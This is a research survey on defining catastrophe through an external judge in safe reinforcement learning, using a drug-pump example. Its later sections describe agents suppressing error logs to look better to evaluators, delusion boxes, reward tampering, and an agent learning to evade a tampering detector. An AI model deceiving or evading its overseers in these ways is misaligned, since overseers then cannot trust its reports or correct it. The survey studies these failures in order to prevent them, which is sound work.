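# Catastrophe as the verdict of an external judge over an agent's history

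## An agent, its history and a judge of catastrophe

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent acts, observes what follows, receives a reward and changes its behaviour. Safe exploration is the part of that field that deals with mistakes that cannot be undone, such as a car hitting a pedestrian. To prove anything about such mistakes, a theorist must first define which ones count. Some theorists define them through the environment, as states from which the agent cannot return, or through the reward, as unlimited losses. Others use an external judge, a person or procedure that examines what the agent observed and did and decides whether it was catastrophic. The agent then has to learn to do well without ever doing anything the judge calls catastrophic.

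### Histories, policies and environments

At each step t, the agent takes an action aₜ and the environment then returns an observation oₜ. The history hₜ is the sequence of all actions and observations so far, a₁o₁a₂o₂…aₜoₜ. Many models divide time into episodes, which are stretches of interaction with a start and an end. A transcript is the history of a finished episode.

A policy π is a rule that gives, for every history h, the probability π(a | h) of each next action. An environment ν is the matching rule for observations: ν(o | h, a) is the probability of observing o after history h and action a. Once both rules are in place, every finite history has a definite probability, which comes from multiplying the steps together:

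P(hₜ) = π(a₁) · ν(o₁ | a₁) · π(a₂ | h₁) · ν(o₂ | h₁, a₂) · … · π(aₜ | hₜ₋₁) · ν(oₜ | hₜ₋₁, aₜ)

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses the same product, with the reward included in the agent's observations. The probabilities of all finite histories determine a probability measure over infinite histories, so the chance that something ever happens is well defined.

Textbooks usually assume a Markov decision process, in which the agent sees a state, and what comes next depends only on that state and the action. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, drop this assumption because an agent in a complex environment hardly ever sees exactly the same state twice. The whole history also matters when judging catastrophe, because what makes an action disastrous may have happened several steps earlier.

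### The judge, and a pump

The judge is a function C that takes a finite history h and returns 1 if h is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The chance that policy π commits a catastrophe in environment ν within T steps is the probability, under the measure above, that C returns 1 on the history at some step up to T.

This definition is attractive because it leaves open what counts as a catastrophe. Ebtekar and Cohen use a function of this kind in a safety theorem. Their agent hands control to a trusted helper whenever the reward it expects drops below a threshold. They prove that, for any yes-or-no test on histories that has a short enough description, the agent never makes the test come out "yes" before a helper has. If such a test picks out catastrophes and the helpers never cause one, the agent never causes one either.

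The running example is a pump that gives 0, 1 or 2 units of a drug at each step. The judge calls a history catastrophic if any three consecutive doses sum to more than 4. Of the 27 possible runs of three doses, four exceed this limit: 2,2,2 and the three orderings of 2, 2 and 1. No single dose is catastrophic by itself. After 2,2, a dose of 1 or 2 makes the history catastrophic, but after 0,2, a dose of 2 is safe. Repeating 2,2,0 forever is also safe, because any three consecutive doses are two 2s and a 0, which sum to 4.

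If a pump picks each dose at random from three equally likely options, every run of three doses has probability 1/27. Four of these runs are catastrophic, so the chance of catastrophe by the third step is 4/27, or about 15%. Counting the longer runs that avoid all four bad triples gives a 52% chance of catastrophe by the ninth step. After fifty steps, fewer than one in a hundred such pumps has avoided catastrophe.

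### When one mistake is final

Learners are usually judged by their regret, which is the reward that a reference policy would have earned over T steps minus the reward the learner earned. The reference is often the best policy for the environment, which the learner does not know at the start. A learner counts as successful when its regret is sublinear, meaning it grows more slowly than T, so that the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. This standard allows early blunders as long as blunders become rare over time.

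That allowance doesn't help if a single mistake can lose everything. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives the smallest example. The agent starts in state s₁ with two actions, a and b. As long as it takes a, it receives a reward of 1 per step. If it ever takes b, it moves to state s₂ and receives 0 forever, whatever it does next. State s₂ is a trap, a state in which the agent can never recover the long-run value it has lost. No algorithm does well in both this environment and a second one with a and b exchanged.

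The result holds even if the learner randomizes. Before its first action the learner has seen nothing, so it takes a with some probability p that is the same in both environments. It falls into the trap at once, losing all T units of reward, with probability 1 − p in the original environment and p in the exchanged one. One of those two probabilities is at least one half, so in at least one environment the expected regret is at least T/2. This bound is linear in T, and nothing the learner does later can reduce it. The learner could identify its environment from a single observation, but it gets that observation only after its first action, when it may already be in the trap.

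The idea predates Kosoy's version. Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) described a pair of environments in which the agent's first output sends it either to heaven, with reward 1 ever after, or to hell, with reward 0, and showed that no single system can perform well in both environments. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An untried action might lead to paradise or to disaster, so the agent can neither ignore it nor risk it.

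The agent in this example has no harmless option and no way to probe gently, but adding either one would not be enough in general. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) gives the agent a harmless option. At each step it can abstain, for a reward of 0, or commit, for a reward that is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. Abstaining reveals nothing about what committing would have brought. The paper then considers inputs that all lie at distance T from anything the agent knows, in two possible worlds. In one, committing always earns 1. In the other it earns 1 − LT, where L limits how fast rewards may change from one input to another. Averaged over the two worlds, regret is at least (LT − 1)/2 for an agent that ever commits and at least T/2 for one that never does. Both bounds grow linearly with T, so an agent that avoids ruin by always abstaining still has regret that grows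 at least linearly.

*When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) gives a subtler reason why gentle probing fails, which is that safe actions may not yield enough evidence. Saligrama requires the controller to be safe under every model of the environment that is plausible at the start, and measures its regret against the best safe policy that knows the true model. Whether the controller can adapt depends on how much evidence it can gather before commitment, the first action that would leave no safe continuation if the worse model were true. In one example, a controller sends commands to a device that may be healthy or worn. Larger commands earn more reward and give more informative readings, but on a worn device they also use up a fixed heat margin d₀, at a rate of θ times the square of the command. Before the controller exceeds what a worn device could bear, it can gather at most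 θd₀/2σ² units of evidence, where σ² is the variance of the sensor noise. This limit doesn't grow with the length of the run, T, but the controller needs about 2 log T units to keep the chance of ruining a worn device below 1/T².

With θ = 1, d₀ = 8 and σ = 1, the ceiling is 4 units, while a run of 1,000 steps requires about 13. The controller must therefore treat a healthy device as a worn one, and its regret is linear. The result reverses when safe experiments can be repeated and remain informative. In a braking example, where hard braking is both safe and informative, Saligrama proves regret of order √(T log T). The impossibility therefore applies when the informative action is also the fatal one, or when both draw on one limited budget, but not in every dangerous environment.

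### How resets and no-trap assumptions hide the problem

Many theorems in reinforcement learning guarantee sublinear regret, but none of them contradicts the argument above, because each makes an assumption that removes the difficulty.

The bluntest assumption is that there are no traps. In an ergodic environment, the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from any mistake. Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* shows that some classes of environments admit no policy that learns to be optimal in all of them, but that the class of ergodic Markov decision processes admits one. For simpler problems in which actions do not change the situation, Liaw and Plaut point out that bounding the reward serves the same purpose, because no single step can then lose more than a fixed amount.

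Episodes also hide the trap, because if the environment returns to its starting state after each one, the worst mistake can ruin only one episode. An agent that runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of falling into a trap at each step has a probability of about 0.00005 of staying free for 10,000 steps. If the same 10,000 steps are split into a hundred equal episodes with a reset after each, the agent falls into a trap in nine or ten of them on average, and starts afresh each time. The agent is equally reckless in both cases, but in the second it depends on someone else to reset the environment.

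In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) measured the difference in simulated robotics tasks whose irreversibility they could adjust. In one task, a robot arm moves an object about a table, and an object that falls off is permanently out of reach. As the goal moved closer to the edge, the share of runs without resets that ended in this state rose from 10% to 95%. With resets it stayed at zero. The researchers then put a shelf under the edge, within the arm's reach. Objects left the table as often as before, yet no run ended trapped, which rules out the explanation that the task had merely become harder. In a related navigation task, one method that plans with a learned model of the world found a safe route past the trap, but it fell in repeatedly while exploring. Ordinary learning standards would count this as a success, but the method is useless where a single fall is irreversible.

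A third way out is to change the standard for judging the agent. After showing that no agent can do well in both heaven and hell, Hutter proposed in 2000 to compare the agent's choices with the best choices from the same history, including the agent's own past errors. The wrong turn into hell then counts as one wrong decision instead of a loss of T units of reward. Hutter thought this fairer to an agent that had too little information to choose well, and it is a fairer way to assign blame. But it doesn't guarantee safety, because all actions in hell are equally bad, so whatever the agent does there counts as optimal.

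*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) applies the weaker standard to agents that are sure to approach optimal behaviour, judged from wherever they are, in every environment a computer could simulate. It shows that, unless the true environment at some point offers near-maximal reward for ever, then for any event, including the agent's own destruction, such an agent will with probability 1 either cause it or lose the ability to cause it. This is because the agent has to try everything to be sure of eventually behaving near-optimally in all of those environments.

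So the missing knowledge has to come from outside the agent's own experience. Ebtekar and Cohen state that an agent in a fully general environment cannot guarantee safety on its own. The knowledge can come from a mentor, who shows the agent what action they would take, or from a judge.

### Christiano's model of learning with a judge

Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what people intend, proposed the model in 2016. He calls an event a catastrophe if it is so bad that one is unwilling to let it happen even once.

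The agent interacts with the world over a sequence of episodes. Each episode produces a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript of observations and actions. Ordinary supervised learning, where a system learns to label inputs, is the special case in which each transcript contains a single input and the answer. During training, the learner has access to a judge who can say whether any given transcript is catastrophic. Christiano's example is a quality assurance analyst who reads the transcript and gives an opinion.

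The learner may submit any sequence of observations and actions to the judge, including sequences that no real episode has produced, so it can begin training on hypothetical cases alone before its first real episode. It may not consult the judge during a real episode, because an analyst would not have time to review each proposed action. The agent must therefore learn what it needs to know about catastrophe before the episode begins.

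If a real episode ever produces a catastrophic transcript, the learner fails immediately. Two numbers measure how good a learning algorithm is: the probability of such a failure, and the total reward given that no failure occurs. Keeping them separate matters because, in a single score with a large penalty for catastrophe, enough reward could outweigh a small risk, and someone would have to decide how large the penalty should be.

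Counting a single catastrophe as failure would be unreasonable if catastrophe were sometimes unavoidable, so the model assumes that some policies never produce a catastrophic transcript, no matter what the world does. Regret usually compares the learner with the best policy in some class, but here the comparison includes only the policies in that class that never make a catastrophic decision.

The pump example illustrates the adjustment. Suppose an episode lasts six steps and its reward is the total dose divided by 12, the most that six steps can deliver. A pump that always gives 2 would score 1, but it causes a catastrophe at the third dose. A safe episode consists of two blocks of three doses, each totalling at most 4, so it can deliver at most 8 units. The pattern 2,2,0,2,2,0 delivers exactly 8, so the learner's target is a reward of 2/3 per episode. A pump that always gives 1 is equally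 safe but earns only 1/2. The random pump causes a catastrophe in 36% of episodes and completes ten episodes in a row without one about once in ninety attempts.

The setting described so far is the online version, in which every real episode counts. In the batch version, the learner first receives many training episodes, and neither catastrophes nor low rewards in them are penalized. Only the reward and the probability of catastrophe at test time count. This version suits a system that can be trained in a simulator or on a closed track, but not one that is trained among the people it could harm. Kosoy doubts that a simulation can reflect all the intricacies of the physical world in such cases.

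If the learner could ask the judge unlimited questions, the problem would be easy in principle. The learner would search for imaginary environments that lead it into catastrophe and train on those it finds until none are left. This search takes exponentially long, so the number of verdicts is studied as a separate question.

### How the judge gets round the impossibility

Christiano's model does not refute the two-environment argument. Suppose that, in Kosoy's pair, the judge condemns any history in which the agent lands in s₂. Before acting, the learner submits every hypothetical transcript it can think of. It learns that landing in s₂ is catastrophic whether it took a or b. Both answers are correct, but the learner cannot infer from them which action leads to s₂ in the world it is about to enter.

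Kosoy's pair also breaks the model's own assumption. s₂ can follow either action, so no policy is safe against everything the world might do. The same problem arises whenever a judge looks only at outcomes and the environment can do anything, because for any observation the judge would condemn, some environment produces it whatever the agent does.

One way to restore the assumption is to limit what the environment can do. The other is to let the verdict depend on the agent's choices as well as on what happened to it. Christiano does this by calling a transcript catastrophic only if the agent made a bad decision given plausible observations. A judge who condemns action b itself, before its consequence appears, solves Kosoy's problem, but only because the judge already knows which of the two environments is real, something the agent could not safely learn.

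The pump meets the assumption because its catastrophes depend only on the doses, which it chooses. A pump that always gives 0 is safe whatever the patient's readings show, and so is one that repeats 2,2,0. The learner can also ask about 2,2,1 without giving those doses to anyone, and the answer will still hold if the pump later gives them. Much of what the model achieves depends on examples being like this one, where someone can recognise the danger from a written description.

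Christiano's protocol specifies when the learner may ask and what happens after a failure, but it largely takes the judge for granted. In the case of the pump, the judge might read the log of doses that the machine sent, or might know what reached the patient. The verdict on 2,2,1 could apply to the whole run or only to the final 1, and the learner would learn something different in each case. If the harm shows only days later, the pump will have given many more doses before anyone condemns the first three, and some harms may never show in a finite log. An analyst has limited time to review hypothetical transcripts, and may pass 2,1,2 by oversight or condemn 2,0,2 out of nervousness. Two doctors may also put the limit at 4 and at 5, each with good reasons, which leaves the function C without a definite value on exactly the histories that a reward-seeking pump will approach.

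## Where the judge sits and what it can see

Unlike a human judge, the function C has no location, and the agent can't change which verdict it assigns to a given history. A doctor in another building who reads the pump's log the next morning knows only what the log contains. A doctor on the ward can watch the pump at work, but the pump's behaviour can then affect what she sees and how she judges it. A theorem about C applies to the first doctor only if the log records everything that matters to the verdict, and to the second only if she sees everything that matters and the pump doesn't influence her.

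Even the idealised function runs into trouble if it looks at the wrong part of the history.

### Why a judge of outcomes leaves no safe policy

*Learning with catastrophes* (paulfchristiano, 2019), Christiano's post on the forum LessWrong, assumes that some policies are safe whatever the world does. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out in a comment that this is a strong assumption.

Suppose the judge sees only observations, so that C(a₁o₁…aₜoₜ) = g(o₁…oₜ) for some function g, and that it condemns at least one sequence of them, o₁\*…oₖ\*. Let ν\* be an environment that ignores the agent's actions and returns o₁\* at the first step, o₂\* at the second and so on. A very short computer program can do this, since it needs only a list of k observations. Under any policy, random or not, the history in ν\* contains the condemned sequence after k steps, so the probability of catastrophe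 is 1. If the environment may be anything a computer could simulate, ν\* is one of the possibilities, so no policy is safe in all of them.

This is worse than Kosoy's pair of environments, where each environment had a safe action but the learner didn't know which action it was. Here every policy fails in a single environment, even if the agent knows which environment it is in. Suppose a doctor sees only the patient's blood pressure and condemns the pump after three very low readings in a row. If the patient has internal bleeding, the doctor will condemn the pump even if it gives 0 throughout.

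Shah named the same two remedies as before, limiting the environment and judging the agent's actions, and each brings difficulties of its own.

### Limiting the environment

The same problem arises in reactive synthesis, which builds controllers automatically from logical specifications. A specification is unrealizable if no system can satisfy it against every behaviour of the environment. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) gives an example from hardware design. A device receives requests and cancellations, and issues grants. It must eventually grant every request, but it may not issue a grant in the step after a cancellation or another grant. An environment that cancels at every step makes this impossible, just as ν\* makes safety impossible.

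The usual repair is to add an assumption about the environment and require the system to meet the specification only where the assumption holds. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) defines an assumption as any non-empty set of environment strategies, because every system would trivially meet the requirement if the set were empty. Choosing a good set is harder. If the designer assumes that the environment never cancels, the device becomes possible, but it can then ignore the cancel signal. Chatterjee and colleagues look for the weakest assumption that still works. One candidate is that every request is followed by a step with either a grant or no cancellation. They show that in some cases no unique weakest assumption exists, so someone has to choose. For the pump, this means choosing which patients to design for, and the safety guarantee covers only those patients.

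A conditional guarantee also has a loophole. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) illustrates it with a football coach who promises the owners a win if no player gets injured. The coach can keep this promise by winning the match, or by injuring a player in the last few minutes. Similarly, a controller can satisfy "if the assumption holds, then the guarantee holds" by forcing the environment to break the assumption. Even if the controller doesn't cause the failure, it no longer has to meet the guarantee once the assumption has failed. A flight control system designed for a limited number of simultaneous arrivals could stop serving every plane as soon as one too many appeared. One remedy that Bloem and colleagues discuss is to accept only systems that never prevent the environment from meeting the assumptions.

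### Judging the decision

Christiano mostly takes the other way out, requiring that the decision be catastrophically bad and that the observations be plausible. By "plausible" he means that one has a right to expect the agent to handle them.

The condition about decisions deals with ν\*. If the readings are low whatever the pump does, the judge acquits a pump that gave 0, because it made no bad decision. More generally, a policy that is safe in every environment exists if, after each history the judge has not condemned, the agent has an action that the judge will not condemn whatever observation follows. For the pump, a dose of 0 is always such an action.

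The plausibility condition limits the environment through the verdict instead of a list of permitted worlds, which brings back the coach's loophole. A pump that could scramble its own sensor would make its observations implausible, and a judge who applied the condition mechanically would then excuse every later dose. To prevent this, the judge has to treat the scrambling itself as a catastrophically bad decision, made while the observations were still plausible.

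In the comments on the post, a reader, rmoehn, told Shah that Christiano had already dealt with the objection, since his judge sees actions and applies the two conditions. Shah replied that the question was what must be true of such a judge in practice. He suspected that judging actions would mean asking whether they would knowably cause something bad. If so, the learner would avoid only the catastrophes it could have foreseen, which is less than Christiano's definition of catastrophe seems to imply. rmoehn answered that an agent charged with preventing every catastrophe would use its resources to foresee and prevent disasters instead of doing its task, so the judge must decide when to hold it accountable. Shah broadly agreed but wanted the post to state this as a necessary property of the judge. rmoehn accepted that, and Christiano did not join the exchange.

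On a different point, Shah initially doubted that a corrigible agent, roughly one that helps people oversee and correct it, needs explicit training against catastrophe. Wei Dai, another commenter, replied that without such training an agent might look corrigible on its training data and then do something malign after deployment, and Shah accepted this.

Holding an agent accountable takes a standard of care, and engineers of self-driving cars have written one down in detail. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it. A car with other cars on all sides has no such action, because it cannot stop any of them from hitting it, and a car that had to avoid this position could never leave the parking lot. They therefore ask only that a car take reasonable care. A car that follows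 another, for instance, must keep a distance of at least

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/2b − v_f²/2B

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is the maximum acceleration it is allowed during that time. After that it must brake at a rate of at least b. B is the maximum braking rate it has to expect from the car in front.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 1 second, a = 2 and b = 4 metres per second squared. The required distance is 56.5 metres if B is 8 and 41.5 metres if B is 5. A driver who stays 50 metres behind is careless if we assume other drivers can brake at 8, but careful if we assume they can brake only at 5. If B has no limit, the distance grows to 81.5 metres, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that normal traffic would be impossible under that rule. They want regulators to set these values.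 A judge of decisions therefore still needs an assumption about the environment, because nobody can tell whether a decision was careless without some idea of what might have followed.

A car that responds properly whenever the distance becomes unsafe will provably never hit the car in front, as long as that car neither brakes harder than B nor reverses. If every driver follows the rules, there are no accidents. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) adds that safety is often unachievable when others break the rules, but a car that follows them is still not responsible for the accident. In *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018), a car is responsible for a collision if the situation was dangerous and the car broke the policy at some point after the danger began. A car that follows the policy is therefore never responsible. The paper poses as an open problem whether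 every accident has at least one responsible party; if some accident has none, a judge of decisions would have nobody to condemn for it.

### Two worlds behind one history

A judge who weighs actions and observations together still knows only what is in the history. Suppose the pump's log shows doses of 2, 1 and 1 units, and the total of 4 is allowed. In 30% of the cases that produce this log, a nurse has loaded a double-strength vial, so the patient has received a harmful dose equivalent to 8 units. In the other 70%, the patient is fine. Passing this history is therefore wrong 30% of the time, and condemning it is wrong 70% of the time. Choosing at random doesn't help, because a judge who condemns with probability q errs with probability 0.3(1 − q) + 0.7q = 0.3 + 0.4q, which is never below 0.3. In general, if p is the probability of harm given the history, any verdict on that history is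 wrong with probability at least min(p, 1 − p).

The limit also applies to the mathematical function C, since its only input is the history. A theorist can make C correct by definition by defining catastrophe as whatever C classifies as one, but this doesn't help the patients with the double-strength vial. A fuller record would help, because if the log included the vial's strength, the two cases would have different histories and a judge could get both right.

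An agent trained by such a judge may also learn to produce ambiguous histories on purpose. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies this in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system on people's choices between pairs of its runs. In the paper's model, the evaluator sees observations that depend on the states of the world, but not the states themselves. The evaluator forms a belief about which states produced the observations and tends to prefer the run with the higher expected value under that belief. Training then favours the policy that looks best to the evaluator, even though another policy may be better.

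Their main example is a software assistant that can suppress error messages while it installs a program. When the log shows nothing about the program, the evaluator assigns probability p to a hidden failure and 1 − p to the assistant never having tried. Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 and an untouched system 0. The evaluator then scores a visible failure at −5 but a log that shows nothing at −5p, which is −0.5 if p is 0.1. In that case, hiding the error raises the assistant's score by 4.5 points without repairing anything.

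Lang and colleagues prove that this holds beyond the example. They compare a policy with a truly optimal one. The policy shows deceptive inflation if it looks better and the evaluator overestimates it more. It shows overjustification if it gives up real value and the evaluator underestimates it less, as when an assistant fills the log with unwanted details to prove that it did the work. Suppose each state always produces the same observation, the best-looking policy is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy does not look best. Then the best-looking policy must show at least one of the two faults.

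A learner that knows exactly how the evaluator forms beliefs can sometimes correct for them, but not always. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the learner can infer only an average of the two cases' values from the feedback. In four simulated cases, a learner with a correct model of the evaluator found the optimal policy in three and kept hiding errors in the fourth. The problem disappears if the evaluator knows the agent's exact policy and reasons perfectly about the environment, because the evaluator can then calculate how well the policy does without observing anything. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, but it shows that the problem comes from judging a policy by what the evaluator observes of its behavior.

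### When the agent can reach the judge

So far the agent could choose what the judge would see only by changing the state of the world. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau consider an agent that controls its own inputs directly, through what they call a delusion box. At each step, the agent outputs an ordinary action and a small program dₜ. The world produces an observation, the program transforms it, and the agent receives the result. At first the program leaves everything unchanged, but an agent whose reward is part of its observation can write a program that always shows the maximum reward of 1.

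Ring and Orseau also estimate when the agent will start using the delusion box. Let P be the probability that the agent assigns to having a box, and r̄ the reward it expects per step if it has one but doesn't use it. Using the box is worth more than P and not using it is worth less than P·r̄ + (1 − P), so the agent will use the box at the latest when P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). That threshold is 2/3 when r̄ is 0.5 and about 0.91 when r̄ is 0.9, so a higher r̄ delays the switch but doesn't prevent it. They argue that agents built to reach an observable goal or to predict their observations will also use the box. An agent that seeks knowledge has a reason not to rely on it, because the box hides the world the agent is trying to learn about.

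This model has no judge, but it matters for anyone who judges histories. The observations recorded in a history are the ones the agent received from the box. A judge who reads only those observations sees whatever the agent programmed the box to show. A judge who also reads the actions has a chance of detecting this, because the program is part of the action and a complete record would include it.

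In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) place the person who decides the reward inside the environment. The state of the world affects what this person observes, the person chooses a reward, and a signal carries it to the agent. The agent can interfere at each of these points. A robot with a reward button on its head could bang its head against a wall to press the button. A household robot could take its owner's vinyl records hostage and break one whenever the reward is too low. These examples are imaginary, but Everitt and Hutter also cite a real case in which an agent that was supposed to grasp an object placed its hand so that it only appeared to the human evaluator to be grasping it.

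They define misalignment as the expected absolute difference, given how the agent actually behaves, between the utility the agent assigns to its history and the utility the human would expect from the world given that history. They prove that the agent's true value to the human is at least its value by its own standard minus this misalignment. This bound offers little reassurance if the agent maximises the reward signal, because every history with full reward at every step is then optimal by the agent's standard, whether the reward came from good work or from threats.

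An agent's action can change the judge's verdict by changing the patient's condition, which affects what the judge observes. The action influences the verdict separately from the harm if it would change the verdict even with the patient's condition held fixed. Giving a smaller dose improves the verdict by preventing harm, whereas editing the log changes only the verdict. A learner that receives only verdicts cannot distinguish these actions, because both change the verdict from "catastrophic" to "harmless".

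*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives a test for when an agent has a reason to interfere with its judge. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases the reward it observes. Influencing the judge can therefore be an instrumental goal only if a chain of causes runs from the agent's decision through the judge to the reward. Without such a chain, the agent has no reason to interfere, however capable it is. A causal diagram can show that the chain exists, but not whether the agent will want to use it.

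*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) leaves the judge within the agent's reach but removes the benefit of interfering with it. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy, so they may differ. It carries out one, asks the judge about the other, and learns only from the judge's answer.

For example, suppose the agent can work, which the judge rates 1, or tamper, which the judge rates 0 but which adds 10 to whatever score the agent receives. The agent currently does each half the time. If it asks the judge about the action it takes, working scores 1 and tampering scores 10, so it learns to tamper. If it instead chooses which action to ask about independently of the action it takes, tampering adds 10 to half of the answers about each action. Working then scores 6 on average and tampering scores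 5, which preserves the true difference of 1. Uesato and colleagues prove that the average learning step is the same as with untampered scores, provided that tampering adds the same amount whichever action the agent asks about.

Tampering can't add an amount to a verdict that is either catastrophic or harmless, but much of the protection remains. If tampering makes the judge answer "harmless" to everything, and the agent tampers with probability t, the average difference between the verdicts on a harmful and a harmless action shrinks from 1 to 1 − t but still favors the harmless action. The method fails if an action improves only the verdict on itself. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandizing and expect real settings to contain them. For example, if tampering adds 10 only to the scores for questions about tampering, these questions score 5 on average, while questions about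 working score 1.

They tested the method in a simulated three-dimensional world, where the agent collected apples and could push around the blocks that stored its feedback. An ordinary reinforcement learner tampered in 78% of episodes and earned an average return of 1.0. An agent that learned from approval of its actions, looking only one step ahead, tampered in 18% and earned 13.4. With decoupling, these figures became 6% and 13.7. A comparison agent that learned from rewards it could not corrupt also tampered in 6% of episodes, so the tampering that remained with decoupling was probably accidental. Even without decoupling, an agent that did not plan ahead to create chances to tamper achieved most of the improvement.

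Christiano's protocol has some of the same protection, because the agent's actions in an episode cannot affect verdicts the judge gave before that episode began. They can still affect the verdicts the judge gives before the next episode.

### How competent the judge must be

Christiano accepts a human judge only for weak AI systems, because a powerful one might take catastrophic actions that look inoffensive to a person. For powerful systems, he wants the judge to be a team of humans and AI systems that is more competent than the system in training. The team also needs an adequate solution to what he calls the informed oversight problem, which is roughly how an overseer can learn enough about why a system acted to evaluate the action. Such a team is hard to assemble because someone must already have trained its AI systems to be trustworthy.

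An experiment by Uesato and colleagues shows why a judge that does well against one agent may fail against another. They trained a neural network to detect tampering and used it to penalise the agent. The detector caught every episode with tampering when they tested it on an agent that had never trained against it. An agent that did train against it learned to alternate between the blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

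Decoupling doesn't reduce the need for competence either, because its guarantee assumes that the judge's approval is accurate. Accuracy may be harder when the judge has to imagine the consequences of an action that nobody took. Lang and colleagues suggest that evaluators could question the agent about the parts of the world they cannot see, but getting a system to report what it knows is an unsolved problem. Until it is solved, skill cannot make up for missing information. Even the best pharmacologist, given only the log 2,1,1, is wrong at least 30% of the time and would judge more accurately after checking the vial.

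## Judging whole histories or single steps

Christiano's judge reads a whole transcript, but most algorithms for safe exploration are designed for labels on single actions. Low and Kumar (2024) note in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* that researchers in the field typically score unsafe behaviour using only the immediate state and action.

A history verdict is the value C(h) for a history h. A step label is a value c(s, a), which is 1 if taking action a in state s is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. Step labels reproduce a history verdict if a history is catastrophic exactly when it contains at least one bad step:

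C(h) = max over all steps t of c(sₜ, aₜ)

For the pump, no step labels can separate harmful runs from harmless ones if the state leaves out earlier doses. Labelling a dose of 2 as unsafe would rule out the harmless run 2,2,0, but labelling it as safe would allow the harmful run 2,2,2.

In the position paper *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, Osogami (2025) argues for a similar reason that regulators should look at the sequences of actions that AI agents take on their own. Developers can recognise and exclude harmful single actions, but nobody can be sure that thousands or millions of individually harmless actions are harmless together. Osogami also prefers sequences because an agent's actions are easy to observe, while the states of an open-ended environment are hard even to define. The simplest version of the proposal lets an agent take T actions in a row if all sequences of up to T − 1 actions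 have very low risk. The pump is a counterexample to that version, because all nine sequences of two doses are harmless but 4 of the 27 sequences of three are catastrophic.

### How much of the past the state must hold

Labels on single steps can always reproduce a verdict on a history if the state records enough of the past. The crudest way to ensure this is to use the whole history as the state. An action is then bad if the history was harmless before it and is catastrophic after it. If the verdict also depends on the observation that follows, the label must apply to the action and observation together. This works for any judge under which no later step can make a catastrophic history harmless again.

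The drawback is that the learner never returns to the same state, so a label on one state doesn't directly help in any other. After ten doses, the pump could be in any of 3¹⁰ = 59,049 states.

The pump needs to remember only its last two doses. Each dose can be 0, 1 or 2, so there are 9 states and 27 state-dose pairs. Four of these pairs are bad: a dose of 1 or 2 after 2,2, and a dose of 2 after either 2,1 or 1,2. The starting state is 0,0, because doses before the start count as zero. With this memory added, the pump's problem is an ordinary Markov decision process with ordinary step labels.

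Even nine states are more than necessary. After 0,0 or 1,0 or 2,0, the pump may give any dose, and what it may do later depends only on that dose and the 0 before it. These three states are therefore interchangeable. The states 0,1 and 1,1 are also interchangeable with each other, so merging each group leaves six states.

In general, two histories are interchangeable if adding the same continuation to both always gives the same verdict. When there are finitely many possible actions and observations, a judge can work with finite memory exactly when all histories fall into finitely many interchangeable groups. This is the Myhill–Nerode theorem of computer science. In that case the judge can be a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads the history one step at a time and changes state by a fixed rule. The automaton for the pump needs seven states, the six above and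 one for histories that are already catastrophic.

Many realistic rules pass this test. A lifetime limit of 100 units, for instance, needs 101 states for the running total and one more for histories that exceed it. A limit on the average dose does not pass. Suppose the judge condemns the pump as soon as its average dose exceeds 1 unit. Six doses of 2 raise the average to 12/11 if they follow five doses of 0, but only to exactly 1 if they follow six. Five 0s and six 0s therefore need different states, and by the same argument each number of 0s needs its own state. The learner could still keep a single running count, but the count has no upper limit, so theorems whose bounds grow with the number of states would guarantee nothing.

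If episodes have a fixed length, a finite automaton can apply any rule, but it may need many states. For example, if the judge condemns a 20-dose episode whenever its second half exactly repeats its first, the automaton needs 59,049 states at the midpoint alone.

### Pure-past action masking

Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024) apply this kind of memory in *Pure-Past Action Masking*. For each action, a designer writes a logical formula about the past, and the agent may take the action only when the formula is true. Besides "and" and "not", the formulas use two operators. "Yesterday p" is true if p held at the previous step, and "p since q" is true if q held at some point and p has held ever since. For the pump, the formula for a dose of 1 would be "not (the last dose was 2, and yesterday the last dose was 2)". The formula for a dose of 2 would also rule out 2,1 and 1,2, and the formula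 for a dose of 0 would always be true.

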